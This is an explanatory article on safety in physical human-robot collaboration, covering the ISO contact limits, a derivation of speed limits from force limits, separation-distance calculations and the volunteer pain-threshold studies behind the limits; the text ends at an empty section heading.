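# Intent, correction and safety when robots and people work in physical contact

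## What does close physical work between robots and people involve?

Physical human-robot interaction is the branch of robotics that deals with robots and people who touch each other, directly or through an object they both hold. Factories are its main testing ground. For most of the history of industrial robots, the safety rule in factories was to keep people out while the machine moved. That rule works well for painting car bodies but badly for any job that still needs a person's hands partway through. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes safety rules for industrial robots, set out the case for relaxing it in *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), a technical specification known to engineers as ISO/TS 15066. ISO argued that robots bring precision, power and endurance, while people are good at problems that nobody can specify exactly.

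For example, an assembler might work at a bench with a robot arm mounted at one end. The arm takes a screwdriver from a rack and passes it over, then holds a metal housing steady while the assembler drives in the screws. Before the last screw, the arm's elbow is in the way, so the assembler pushes it aside with a palm. The job takes about a minute, and two people would do it without much thought.

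For the robot to take the second person's place, it must not injure the assembler on contact, whether the arm brushes a sleeve or traps a finger between the housing and the bench. The assembler must also be able to tell what the arm will do, such as when it will let go of the screwdriver and whether it will keep hold of the housing when someone leans on it. And the assembler must be able to change what the arm does in the middle of the job, without calling an engineer.

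A robot can be safe to touch and still fail to respond to a person's correction. An arm that stops at the lightest unexpected touch is unlikely to hurt anybody. But if an assembler pushes its elbow to clear the last screw hole, the controller registers a collision and halts the arm, still in front of the hole. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, a review of the contact limits, point out that a robot could avoid all unsafe behaviour, as the standards define it, by staying switched off. ISO requires that the operator either be able to stop the robot with a single action at any time or have a clear way out of the shared space, but neither lets the operator move the elbow ten centimetres to the left.

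### The machines

The ordinary industrial robot is a strong jointed arm that works inside a fence, or behind a light curtain that shuts it down when somebody steps through. Factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, and installed over 600,000 new ones that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The total does not separate fenced robots from unfenced ones, but *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes most deployed robots as single-purpose units that repeat one task, such as spray-painting cars, and such robots typically work inside a fence.

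Cobots are robot arms sold for work near people. *How Standards and New Technology Enable Humans and Robots to Work Safely* (Franklin, 2019) lists their usual features as light materials, force and torque sensing in the joints, and sometimes rounded corners or a padded skin. The market research firm Interact Analysis estimates that about 57,000 cobots were shipped in 2025, up 14.5% from the year before (*17.3% growth forecast for collaborative robot shipments from 2025-30*, Robotics 24/7, 2026). That is a little under one in ten of the federation's 600,000 installations, though the two bodies count separately and may define cobots differently.

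Cobots traditionally lifted 10 kg or less, but makers now sell "industrial cobots" that lift more than 20 kg. The Chinese maker JAKA has a model that lifts 40 kg and is developing one that lifts 90 kg. An Interact Analysis analyst told Robotics 24/7 that such machines keep their collaborative safety features but control force less precisely. Buyers can therefore infer less than they used to from the word "cobot" about how an arm will behave when it touches a person's hand.

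The safety of a robot depends partly on what it carries. A padded arm is still dangerous if it carries a razor-sharp sheet of metal, and Franklin makes the same point about a welding torch or a heavy part that the gripper might drop. Roberta Nelson Shea, a specialist in robot safety standards, says in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* that a task involving a knife needs a guard, however weak the robot is. In the bench scene the object is a screwdriver, which is harmless handle-first but can injure someone tip-first.

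In 2025, ISO revised ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots. Zanella and colleagues explain in their review that engineers can now design, verify and validate only an application as collaborative, not a robot. A collaborative application is a robot task designed and validated so that people may share the workspace, and it includes the gripper, the workpiece, the fixtures and the bench. ISO made the change partly because of the belief that a cobot is safe by construction and needs no further measures, which Zanella and colleagues treat as a hazard in itself.

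A mobile manipulator is an arm on a wheeled base. The bench in the opening scene stays where it is, so an engineer can work out in advance what the arm might trap a hand against. A mobile manipulator carries its arm to a different table, wall or door frame at each stop, and the engineer has to repeat that analysis for each one. Good counts of these machines are hard to find. The nearest figure covers all transport and logistics robots, which mostly move goods. Buyers bought 117,500 of them in 2025, according to the federation's service-robot release, published by LiveNews.co.nz as *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026).

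Humanoids have a head, arms and usually two legs. The same release puts sales of full-size humanoids at about 7,000 in 2025. Rachman and colleagues cite shipments of roughly 2,500 in 2024 and a projection of around 82,000 for 2026. These figures can't be treated as a single trend, because the federation counts only machines taller than 140 cm sold for commercial and professional work, and the projection may well include smaller or cheaper ones.

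Sales figures do not measure how many humanoids work within reach of people. The federation describes most current uses of humanoids as specialised and often dependent on a person steering them remotely, and it lists safety standards among the obstacles to wider use. It is therefore a fair guess that cobots at fixed stations account for most physical contact between robots and workers today, while most heavy arms remain behind fences and most humanoids are still in pilot projects.

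### Scripted and learned control

Nearly all the safety rules for these machines were developed around scripted robots. To script the screwdriver task, an engineer records a series of positions: above the rack, at the screwdriver, in front of the assembler, at the housing. The engineer can type in coordinates, steer the arm with a handheld control, or take hold of the arm and lead it through the task. The controller then calculates a path between the positions and drives the motors along it, correcting small errors many times a second. A script can contain conditions, such as opening the gripper only when a sensor registers a tug on the screwdriver. But someone has to write each condition in advance, and the arm repeats the same movements until someone changes the program. If a colleague shifts the rack by five centimetres, the arm still goes to the old position and the gripper misses the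 screwdriver.

That rigidity is inconvenient in production, but it makes the safety engineer's job much easier. ISO requires whoever builds the application to identify the reasonably foreseeable contacts, which parts of the body they could affect, and whether the robot could trap the body part or only push it. With a scripted arm, the engineer can run the program slowly and check the path against the bench, the fixtures and the places where hands will be.

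A learned policy replaces the list of positions with a trained model. Training usually starts with demonstrations, in which a person steers the arm through the task many times, often by remote control, while a computer records the camera images, the joint angles and the person's commands. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, which can number in the billions, until the model's output for a recorded situation is close to what the person did in it. The policy computes the movement to the rack from its parameters and the current image instead of following a written "go to the rack" instruction. It can therefore cope with a rack that has moved, but an engineer cannot work out its future paths by reading a program.

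The most prominent policies of this kind are vision-language-action models, which are built on a large model and turn images and words into robot movements. The large model has already learned from pictures and text what a screwdriver looks like and what "hand me the small one" means. Training on robot demonstrations then links that knowledge to movement. In *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) caution that a robot may recognise an object without being able to grip it.

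In operation the cycle runs roughly as follows:

1. The cameras supply an image, the joints report their positions, and the assembler's instruction goes in as text.
2. The model computes a short sequence of movements, often covering about a second or less.
3. An ordinary motor controller carries out some or all of that sequence.
4. A fresh image goes in and the model computes the next sequence.

The time between camera images matters to anyone within the robot's reach. An arm moving at a quarter of a metre per second travels about 12 cm in half a second. If the assembler's hand enters that space just after the camera takes an image, the movements already under way won't account for it. Developers can save time by computing the next sequence while the current one is still running, but Gao and colleagues note that they then have to decide when new observations should override a sequence that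 has already begun. A scripted arm has no better view of the hand, but the assembler has seen it make the same movement many times and can anticipate it.

Camera images also have limits in contact work. They show the shape of the housing but leave its mass, its friction and the state of contact uncertain. A policy that relies on images alone therefore has poor evidence about how hard the gripper is pressing or whether it holds the screwdriver securely. In one of the survey's examples, a gripper closes without securing a cup, so closed fingers do not prove that the gripper is holding an object. Joint and touch sensors help, although a touch sensor's reading does not translate directly into a force.

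Corrections also work differently under scripted and learned control. An engineer who changes a script changes every later run. When the assembler pushes aside an arm running a learned policy, the push changes the next image and joint readings, and so may change the next movement, but it leaves the policy's parameters as they were. For the push to affect later runs, the system must either store it in a memory that the policy draws on, or record it and use it in further training. In the second case, Gao and colleagues add, the new parameters need validation before release.

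### Contact, safety functions and stops

Robot safety engineers divide contact into two kinds. Transient contact is a brief impact from which the body part can recoil, as when the arm knocks the assembler's elbow and the elbow swings away. Quasi-static contact is sustained pressing or clamping, as when the arm lowers the housing onto a finger lying on the bench. Zanella and colleagues describe a typical collision as a short impact followed by slow, sustained contact, and ISO sets the boundary between the two kinds at half a second. More force is permitted in transient contact. Pressure is usually the critical quantity for an edge or a tool tip, and total force for a broad or padded surface such as the robot's forearm.

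Robots have safety functions to keep the arm within such limits, because the ordinary motion program may contain mistakes. A safety function is a part of the control system whose failure would raise the risk and whose reliability the manufacturer or the builder of the application must show. With a monitored speed limit, for example, the motion program commands a speed, and a separate monitor measures the arm's actual speed and stops the arm if it is too high. ISO calls for the settings of safety functions to be protected by a password or something similar, with an identifying code that reveals any change.

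The performance level grades how reliably a safety function works, from a (lowest) to e (highest). Another standard, ISO 13849-1, assigns each level a range of dangerous failures per hour. Level d, which is common in robot safety, means less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, or about 114 years, of continuous running.

People usually describe learned policies by success rate instead. Rachman and colleagues consider a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time, which leaves 100 mistakes a day. Success rate doesn't measure danger, since a robot can fetch the wrong screwdriver without endangering anyone, or complete its task and still crush a finger on the way. But if only one in a thousand of those mistakes could injure someone, the robot would make one dangerous error every ten days. For a robot that runs around the clock, that is about 0.004 per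 hour, some four thousand times the upper bound for level d. Such rates help explain why engineers prefer to keep the safety functions outside the policy.

When a safety function detects a violation, the robot usually makes a protective stop. It halts, but the controller keeps its place in the program so that work can resume. A person triggers an emergency stop, by contrast, typically with the red button. ISO also requires a protective stop whenever the system detects a fault in its own safety-related parts. After such a fault, the robot may not move again until someone deliberately restarts it with the operator outside the shared space. An assembler must therefore put down the screwdriver, step away, reset the arm and start again, and a few such interruptions in a morning make the robot impractical to use.

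Stopping a robot does not always end the danger. An arm that halts while pressing a person's hand against the bench keeps the hand trapped. Franklin reads the ISO guidance as requiring that a trapped person can get free with minimal force even when the robot has no power, and applies this to fingers caught in a gripper too. A two-legged humanoid such as Agility Robotics' Digit 5 may fall over if its motors simply switch off.

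### Four ways of collaborating

ISO/TS 15066 names four methods by which a robot and a person may share a workspace, and Franklin explains them in terms of what the robot may do while the person is there:

- In a safety-rated monitored stop, the robot stands still for as long as a person is in the shared space, and resumes more quickly afterwards than a fenced robot would.
- In hand guiding, the robot moves only while a person directly controls it.
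- In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows as a person comes closer and stops before it can reach them while moving.
- In power and force limiting, the robot may touch the person, but the application keeps the force and pressure of the contact under set limits.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 keeps the methods but renames some of them. iTeh's *Robotics*, a catalogue summary of the standard's first part, lists "monitored standstill" and "hand-guided control" alongside the other two.

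Zanella and colleagues stress that only power and force limiting provides for contact with a robot that is moving under its own program. Handing over the screwdriver therefore depends on it. The push against the elbow fits the list less neatly. It resembles hand guiding, but the list limits hand guiding to robots that move only under the person's control, and this arm was carrying out its own task until the push. The four methods govern distance, motion and force, but none addresses whether the assembler can tell where the arm will go next.

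ISO allows designers to combine the methods, and the bench job would probably require it. The arm could fetch the screwdriver at full speed while the assembler is well clear, slow down as it comes near, limit its force for the handover and the holding, and yield when the assembler pushes it. ISO calls changes between methods particularly critical parts of an application and suggests a visual indicator to mark when collaborative operation begins and ends. At the bench, these changes happen when the assembler is reaching towards the arm.

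## How hard and how fast may a robot touch a person?

The screwdriver handover depends on power and force limiting. This method uses a table of the maximum force and pressure allowed on each part of the body, and whoever builds the application must keep every foreseeable contact within both limits. ISO first published the table in ISO/TS 15066. ISO 10218-2:2025, the part of the main standard that covers complete applications, repeats the limits unchanged in its Annex M, so Zanella and colleagues treat the two documents as equivalent on this point.

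### The limits

DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, prints the limits for 29 spots on the body, grouped into 12 regions. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce the stiffness and effective mass that ISO assigns to each region. These are the values for four regions that an arm at a bench could plausibly reach:

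| Body region | Force limit, sustained (N) | Force limit, brief impact (N) | Lowest pressure limit, sustained (N/cm²) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand and fingers | 140 | 280 | 190 | 75 | 0.6 |
| Forearm and wrist | 160 | 320 | 180 | 40 | 2 |
| Chest | 140 | 280 | 120 | 25 | 40 |
| Face | 65 | 65 (no doubling) | 110 | 75 | 4.4 |

A force of 140 N is about the weight of a 14 kg suitcase. Stiffness is the force needed to press the tissue in by a millimetre. The hand is bony, so it is three times as stiff as the chest. Effective mass is the mass a body part behaves as if it had when struck, which can differ a lot from its actual mass. A thigh weighs about 10 kg, but ISO assigns it an effective mass of 75 kg, the mass of the whole body, because a standing person cannot pull the leg away.

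The pressure limits come from tests of the pressure at which volunteers begin to feel pain, and the force limits come from a survey of the injury literature. For transient contact, most of the limits double, but those for the skull, forehead and face stay the same. DGUV found multipliers of at least two in the literature, usually more, and regards two as conservative. It wants the workplace laid out so that the robot cannot touch the head. Where that isn't possible, the robot must still never touch the eyes or the larynx.

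### From a force limit to a speed limit

An engineer can set the speed of a robot arm before a collision but cannot directly set the force of the collision, so ISO converts each force limit into a speed limit. In the simple collision model it uses, the robot is a single mass m_R moving at speed v, the body part is a mass m_H at rest, and the soft tissue between them is a spring of stiffness k. The force on the person peaks when the spring is most compressed.

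1. At the moment of greatest compression, the two masses are moving at the same speed, u. If they weren't, the spring would still be shortening or already lengthening.
2. Momentum is the same before and during the collision, so m_R v = (m_R + m_H) u, which gives u = m_R v / (m_R + m_H).
3. The robot's kinetic energy before contact was ½ m_R v². At greatest compression, the two masses together have ½ (m_R + m_H) u², which works out as ½ m_R² v² / (m_R + m_H).
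4. The difference has gone into the spring. It comes to ½ μ v², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H). Physicists call μ the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses.
5. A spring pressed with force F stores an energy of F² / 2k.
6. Setting ½ μ v² equal to F² / 2k and solving for v gives the speed limit: **v = F / √(μk)**.

F is the force limit from the table, and k must be in newtons per metre, so the hand's value of 75 N/mm becomes 75,000 N/m. The last form of this equation in Zanella and colleagues' review is missing a square root. In terms of the energy limit U = F² / 2k, the speed should be √(2U/μ).

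ISO reached the same formula by assuming that the robot and the body part do not bounce apart, which is only approximately true of real collisions. Zanella and colleagues show that the assumption is unnecessary. The force peaks before any bounce begins, so the bounce cannot change the peak.

*An energy-centric perspective on safety for physical human-robot interaction under ISO guidelines* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) lists other simplifications that matter more: the blow is head-on and lands at one point, the tissue behaves like a perfect spring, and there is no friction or sideways shear. The momentum step also leaves out any outside force during the collision, including any push from the robot's motors.

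### A worked example

For the robot's effective mass in the formula, ISO uses half the total mass of the moving parts plus the full mass of the payload, meaning the gripper and whatever it holds. An arm with 16 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg payload has an effective mass of 8 + 2 = 10 kg.

If this arm hits a free hand, the reduced mass is 10 × 0.6 / 10.6 = 0.57 kg. The force limit for a brief impact is 280 N, so the greatest speed is 280 / √(0.57 × 75,000), or about 1.4 m/s. For the chest, the reduced mass is 10 × 40 / 50 = 8 kg, and the limit drops to 280 / √(8 × 25,000), about 0.6 m/s. The same sum for other contacts gives the following:

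| Contact with the 10 kg robot | Force limit used (N) | Reduced mass (kg) | Greatest speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free hand | 280 | 0.57 | 1.4 |
| Free forearm | 320 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Chest | 280 | 8.0 | 0.6 |
| Face | 65 | 3.1 | 0.14 |
| Hand trapped against the bench | 280 | 10 | 0.32 |

The allowed speed is lower for the chest than for the hand because the chest barely moves when hit, so 80% of the robot's energy ends up in its tissue. A free hand is pushed away, and its tissue absorbs only about 6%. This difference outweighs the effect of the chest's softer tissue, which stores three times as much energy as the hand's at the same force, about 1.6 joules against 0.5.

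If the robot is much heavier than the hand, the reduced mass is practically the hand's 0.6 kg, and making the robot heavier hardly changes the speed limit. By the formula, a one-tonne machine could strike a free hand at 1.3 m/s. The peak force on the hand might stay under 280 N, but the machine would keep moving with nearly all its energy. Zanella and colleagues warn that this leftover energy can drive further motion after the first impact.

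The last row of the table covers a hand trapped against something behind it, which is often possible at a bench. A trapped hand cannot recoil, so the engineer treats its mass as infinite. The reduced mass then becomes the robot's full 10 kg, and the maximum speed falls from 1.4 to 0.32 m/s. ISO/TS 15066 sets different force limits for clamping and impact but uses the same formula and masses for both. Zanella and colleagues recommend using infinite mass wherever a body part might be unable to move away, which seems right for any task that involves a fixture. DGUV reports that clamping of the hands and lower arms determines the design in most cases. Its guide allows the first peak of force in a clamping contact to reach the impact limit, as the table assumes, but the pressing that follows must stay under 140 N. Keeping the first peak to 140 N as well would mean halving the speed to 0.16 m/s.

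The collision model also shows why a force sensor cannot replace the speed limit. With these masses and stiffnesses, the force on a free hand peaks about 4 milliseconds after first touch, and the force on a chest peaks after about 28 milliseconds. Few arms can detect a contact and brake in that time. The sensor is there to stop the pressing that follows the impact. DGUV therefore expects a robot in such an application to have a monitored force or torque limit, a monitored speed, and a monitored working area that keeps the arm away from the head and neck.

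ISO's rule for effective mass is approximate. The mass that an arm presents depends on its posture and on the direction of the impact, much as a door is easy to push at the handle and hard to push near the hinge. Engineers can compute the true value from a model of the arm. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which ISO's rule was often stricter than necessary, which slowed production. In some postures, however, the true mass is higher than the rule gives, so the speed limit is too high.

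Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi try to lower the arm's effective mass with a controller that makes it yield to a push as though it were lighter. The formula would then allow a higher speed, and in their tests on two robot models the controller reached higher speeds than conventional ones. It is doubtful that the motors of a real arm could make it yield within the first 4 milliseconds of a blow to the hand.

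### Edges and tips

The example so far has assumed a broad, blunt contact. When the contact is small, the pressure limit is the stricter one. *Torque-sensorless control of a high-ratio, backdrivable Wolfrom-gearbox for safe human-centered robotics*, a paper on a gearbox for robots that work near people, gives ISO's energy limit as F² / 2k for force and (A p)² / 2k for pressure, where A is the contact area and p the pressure limit. The pressure limit times the area therefore acts as a second force limit, and the lower of the two applies.

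The back of the hand, its most sensitive spot, has a pressure limit of 190 N/cm² for sustained contact and 380 N/cm² for a brief impact. In a brief impact with a corner of 0.5 cm², the force may therefore not exceed 190 N, and the 10 kg robot's maximum speed drops from 1.4 to 0.9 m/s. The tip of a flat screwdriver, 6 mm wide and 1 mm thick, has an area of only 0.06 cm², which lowers the limits to 23 N and 0.11 m/s. These calculations treat the pressure as even across the contact, but an edge concentrates pressure along its rim and ISO limits the peak pressure, so the permitted force and speed are lower still.

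In practice, the screwdriver tip should not face the hand. According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, ISO/TS 15066 does not allow sharp shapes on a cobot's surface, and earlier work classed shapes with an effective contact area of 0.5 cm² as sharp. That rule covers the robot's own surface, so the builder of the application has to manage the risk from the tool, for example by making the arm present the handle first.

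Designers can also round or pad an edge to spread the force over a larger area, which can let the robot move faster. Sources disagree on how much faster. Zanella and colleagues regard the published force limits as values for a nominal contact area of no more than 1 cm², and conclude that doubling the area to 2 cm² would let the robot move twice as fast. DGUV treats force and pressure as separate tests, and an application must pass both. On that reading, padding raises the permitted speed only until the force limit applies, which for the back of the hand happens at a contact area of about 0.7 cm². DGUV's reading looks safer to follow. It sets a separate force limit because a soft but heavy blow can overload deeper tissue, or knock somebody over, without much pressure on the skin.

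### Keeping a distance instead

Speed and separation monitoring avoids these sums by keeping the robot far enough away that, if the person walks straight at it, it can come to rest before they meet. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* writes the distance out in speeds and times, which in slightly tidied form is:

**S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + ½ v_r T_s + C + Z**

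The first term is the distance the person covers, at speed v_h, while the system reacts (T_r) and the robot brakes (T_s). The second is the distance the robot travels at full speed v_r before it starts to brake. The third is the robot's braking distance, which has a factor of one half because its average speed while braking is half its starting speed. C is the distance a hand or arm can reach into the monitored zone before the sensor detects it, and Z allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

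Suppose the person walks at 1.6 m/s, the robot moves at 1 m/s, and the system takes 0.1 s to react and 0.3 s to stop. The person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m in that time. The robot travels 0.10 m before braking and 0.15 m while braking. The total is 0.89 m before any allowance for sensing. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses 8 cm for C, with sensing fine enough to pick out a hand, and 2 cm for each of the two position errors. These add 12 cm, for a total of 1.01 m.

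The person's movement accounts for nearly two thirds of that metre, so the distance depends heavily on the assumed walking speed. The standard assumption for systems that do not measure walking speed is 1.6 m/s when the person is more than half a metre away and 2.0 m/s when closer (Bricher and Müller, 2025, *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*). The virtual-model paper calculates a distance of only 0.35 m for a robot moving at 0.3 m/s, but it assumes that people approach at no more than 0.8 m/s. At 1.6 m/s, the same cell would need 0.53 m.

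The required distance also depends on the sensor. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a horizontally mounted laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot runs at its normal speed while both fields are clear, slows in proportion as a person crosses the warning field, and stops once the person enters the protective field. A scanner near the floor detects legs but not an outstretched arm, so C has to cover most of an arm's length. Setting C to 0.8 m increases the distance in the worked case to about 1.7 m.

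A metre is too far for passing a tool. A seated assembler can reach perhaps 70 cm, and the distance at handover is zero. The robot could approach more slowly, since a slower robot needs less room. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) rearranges the distance rule to give the maximum speed at each distance. For the robot in the worked case, with the same braking strength, that speed is about 0.5 m/s when the person is 60 cm away and 0.1 m/s at 40 cm. It reaches zero at 32 cm, because a hand moving at 2 m/s covers 20 cm in the reaction time and the sensing allowance takes up the other 12. Under this method, the arm can therefore never cover the last 30 cm to a hand. It can stop and let the assembler reach for the screwdriver, which works, but the person then has to make the whole of the final movement.

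A robot arm that is meant to touch a person's hand while moving needs power and force limiting for the last part of its approach. Bricher and Müller combine the two methods. When somebody comes too close, their system slows the robot to the speed that the contact limits allow for the nearest body part, instead of stopping it. They tested it on a screwdriving task with a KUKA arm, using a camera and trained image models to locate the person, and cut cycle times by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment. They present the work as a feasibility study, and the system has no safety certification.

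At the bench, the arm could cross the room at 1 m/s while the assembler is more than a metre away, then slow to 0.32 m/s, a speed suited to the risk of trapping a hand against the table. The last metre would take about three seconds. People hand things to each other much faster, and a few extra seconds per handover add up in a one-minute job. In *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, a comparison of the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) expect that separation monitoring or ordinary fencing will often suit tasks that need higher speeds better than limited contact.

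### What ISO 10218:2025 changed for contact

The worked example helps explain why ISO replaced the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application". The same arm may touch a free hand at 1.4 m/s with a blunt gripper, but only at 0.32 m/s if there is a bench behind the hand. With a bare screwdriver tip, the limit for a free hand is 0.11 m/s. No single speed limit for the arm alone could cover all three cases. The 2011 edition defined a collaborative robot as a type of machine. Hartmann and colleagues explain that the 2025 edition drops that definition and counts even the task program as part of the application.

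The new edition also gives the contact rules more weight. The 2011 edition named the four methods but gave no technical detail on limiting force, so builders had to combine it with ISO/TS 15066, which was only a supplement. The main text now requires builders to limit contact, to assess contact with the head and face specifically, and to measure the forces and pressures. The instruction handbook must state the effective masses, the contact areas and the limits the builder used.

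The separation formula is in Annex L, which is binding, but the force and pressure limits are in Annex M, which is formally only informative. Hartmann and colleagues still consider the limits an essential reference, because the main text refers to them and a builder who used other values would presumably have to justify them. ISO said in 2016 that it expected the limits to change, and since June 2025 it has listed ISO/TS 15066 as due for revision.

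The other change concerns how reliable the safety functions must be. The 2011 edition asked for performance level d from every robot, unless a risk assessment justified something else. The 2025 edition sorts robots into two classes:

- Class I robots have a manipulator mass of at most 10 kg, exert at most 50 N and move at no more than 250 mm/s. Their safety functions need only performance level b.
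- Class II robots are all the others, and theirs need level d.

Level b tolerates up to one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, ten times the rate level d allows. The idea is that a robot too weak to do much harm can use cheaper safety equipment. The arm in the worked example has 16 kg of moving parts, so it belongs in Class II however slowly it runs.

The 50 N limit is lower than any force limit in ISO's table, including the 65 N for the face. The other two conditions would not be enough without it, because by the collision formula a 10 kg arm with an empty gripper has an effective mass of 5 kg and at 250 mm/s would strike a face with about 105 N. Safety therefore depends heavily on how the force is measured. *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary by the American standards body ANSI, lists a method for determining the maximum force of a Class I robot among the main additions. A test that measured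 only a steady push would miss the brief peak of an impact.

All of this applies to industrial robots. ISO 10218-2 excludes medical and household uses, service robots that the public can approach, and applications that lift people (ISO, 2025). When an arm is mounted on a wheeled base, the standard does not cover hazards from the base's movement. A humanoid that hands a cup to a hotel guest is also outside its scope, although ISO noted in 2016 that the principles could be useful in other areas of robotics.

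## How well do the force limits protect people?

According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, ISO/TS 15066 treats any unintended contact in a collaborative application as a hazard and requires that it not load the body beyond the onset of pain or cause even a slight injury. The experiments behind the limits, and those that followed, provide much more evidence about pain than about injury, because researchers can ask volunteers to tolerate slight pain but not injuries such as a broken finger.

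### Where the numbers came from

The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study that ended in 2014 and is summarised in DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*. The researchers recruited 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 were metalworkers. They held each volunteer still in a jig and pressed a probe against 29 points on the body, raising the force steadily until the volunteer reported pain. A film on the probe recorded the peak pressure.

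Volunteers' pain thresholds varied widely. At the pad of the index finger on the non-dominant hand, the median threshold was 58 N, but the most sensitive tenth felt pain at 35 N or less and the least sensitive tenth only at 102 N or more. The median for the chewing muscle in the jaw was 15 N. Men and metalworkers had higher thresholds, while age made little difference.

ISO reduced this spread to one number per body point by taking the third quartile, as *Human-Robot Collaboration* (Behrens and Pliske, 2019) explains. Three quarters of the measured thresholds lie at or below that value, so a contact right at the limit would already hurt most of the people in the study. The limit for the jaw muscle is 110 N/cm², for example, but the median volunteer felt pain there at 66 N/cm². Calling the limit the onset of pain is therefore not quite accurate, although the pain is slight.

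Zanella and colleagues point out that existing injury data come mostly from cadavers, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, so they are a poor guide to bruising in living people. The limits are based on pain instead. Pain normally starts before injury, so a limit near the pain threshold should leave some margin. The Mainz results support this for slow pressing. In 12,047 measurements, the researchers counted 16 small bruises, about one in 750, all on the pelvis, upper leg or calf. DGUV concludes that the thresholds are a safe limit for clamping healthy people, but warns against applying them to people who are ill.

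That warning applies to many workers. The Mainz sample contained nobody under 18 or over 66, and later studies selected their volunteers in much the same way. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han et al., 2022) tested adults aged 19 to 59 and excluded those whose diabetes, high blood pressure, asthma or musculoskeletal disease might affect the results. Many people with these conditions work in factories. Diabetes can also damage the nerves in the hands, and people with that damage may feel pain late or not at all, so pain is a poor early warning of injury for them.

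The force limits come from a different source, the recommendations for collaborative workplaces that Germany's accident insurers and their research institute, then called BGIA, published in 2009 and revised in 2011. Zanella and colleagues describe these as reference measurements and force criteria meant to keep the risk of minor injury low. According to DGUV's *Pain threshold map*, the Mainz team also took its map of the body from the recommendations.

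Both sources dealt only with slow, sustained contact, so ISO doubled most of the limits to cover impacts. Zanella and colleagues trace the doubling to papers from 1995 and 2003. It was a reasonable stopgap, but it meant the impact limits came from doubling other limits rather than from testing each body point. Behrens and Pliske call most of the limits in that first edition provisional.

### Hitting volunteers with a pendulum

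The Fraunhofer IFF, a research institute in Magdeburg, set out to replace the stopgap with measurements. Its researchers did not initially want to use pain as the threshold. *Fraunhofer IFF Robots Punch People for Research* (Demaitre, 2016) reported the view that the onset of pain was unsuitable because it would restrict robots too much. Design World reported that in the early collision tests the researchers stopped at the first sign of swelling or bruising, or when the volunteer reached the pain threshold. The larger programme that Roland Behrens and the surgeon Gerald Pliske wrote up in 2019 used slight pain as the stopping point throughout.

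The study ran from 2015 to 2019 with five groups of 11 to 41 people and produced about 29,000 individual results. For clamping, a supervisor turned a crank that pushed a rod against the body, and the volunteer worked a switch that made the rod spring back as soon as it hurt. For impacts, the supervisor released a pendulum weighing about 6 or 16 kg from a slightly greater height each time, until the volunteer said "stop". Volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so they could not anticipate the blow and tense their muscles. Physicians ruled out any test on the neck muscle because nerves that control vital functions run close to it, so the neck values are estimates based on the jaw.

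Behrens and Pliske took the third quartile, as ISO does, so the two sets of numbers are directly comparable. Each cell gives the value for sustained contact and then the value for a brief impact:

| Body point | ISO force limit (N) | Behrens and Pliske, force (N) | ISO pressure limit (N/cm²) | Behrens and Pliske, pressure (N/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back of the non-dominant hand | 140 / 280 | 140 / 250 | 190 / 380 | 180 / 470 |
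| Forearm muscle | 160 / 320 | 100 / 170 | 190 / 380 | 60 / 140 |
| Breastbone | 140 / 280 | 90 / 110 | 120 / 240 | 70 / 90 |
| Jaw muscle | 65 / 65 | 50 / 70 | 110 / 110 | 30 / 50 |

ISO's force limits protect the hand well, and the hand is the part of the body that a robot at a bench is most likely to touch. The limits even look strict for impacts to the fingers and palm, where the measured values are 360 to 480 N and ISO's limit is 280 N.

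The limits for the chest and forearm, however, seem too high to prevent pain. ISO allows a brief blow of 280 N to the chest, but the highest pain threshold recorded at the breastbone was only 240 N, so a blow at the limit would probably have hurt every volunteer. Speed is proportional to force in ISO's collision formula, so for a robot with an effective mass of 10 kg, the measured values would lower the speed limit from 0.6 to about 0.25 m/s for the chest and from 1.2 to about 0.7 m/s for the forearm.

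This doesn't prove that the force limits allow injuries. The limits came from criteria for minor injury, so it is not very surprising that some lie above the pain threshold. Behrens and Pliske report that the forces that caused pain were well below those that can cause severe injury. But ISO's stated aim is to avoid pain, and by that standard the limits for the chest and forearm are too high.

Uniformly doubling the limits for impacts also fits the measurements poorly. The measured ratio of brief to sustained force ranged from 1.1 at the temple to 2.8 at the end joint of the dominant forefinger. It was 1.2 at the breastbone and 1.7 on the forearm. ISO was right not to double the limits for the head, and should probably have been just as cautious with the breastbone.

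The experiments also suggest that padding an edge raises the force a person can tolerate, but by less than the increase in contact area. Behrens and Pliske used a hard aluminium probe with rounded edges and a foam-covered one about twice as wide, with roughly four times the area. Their statistical model puts the increase in tolerable force at between 1.3 times, on the upper arm, and 2.7 times, on the palm. A designer therefore shouldn't count on doubling the speed by doubling the area.

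#### The dispute over pressure

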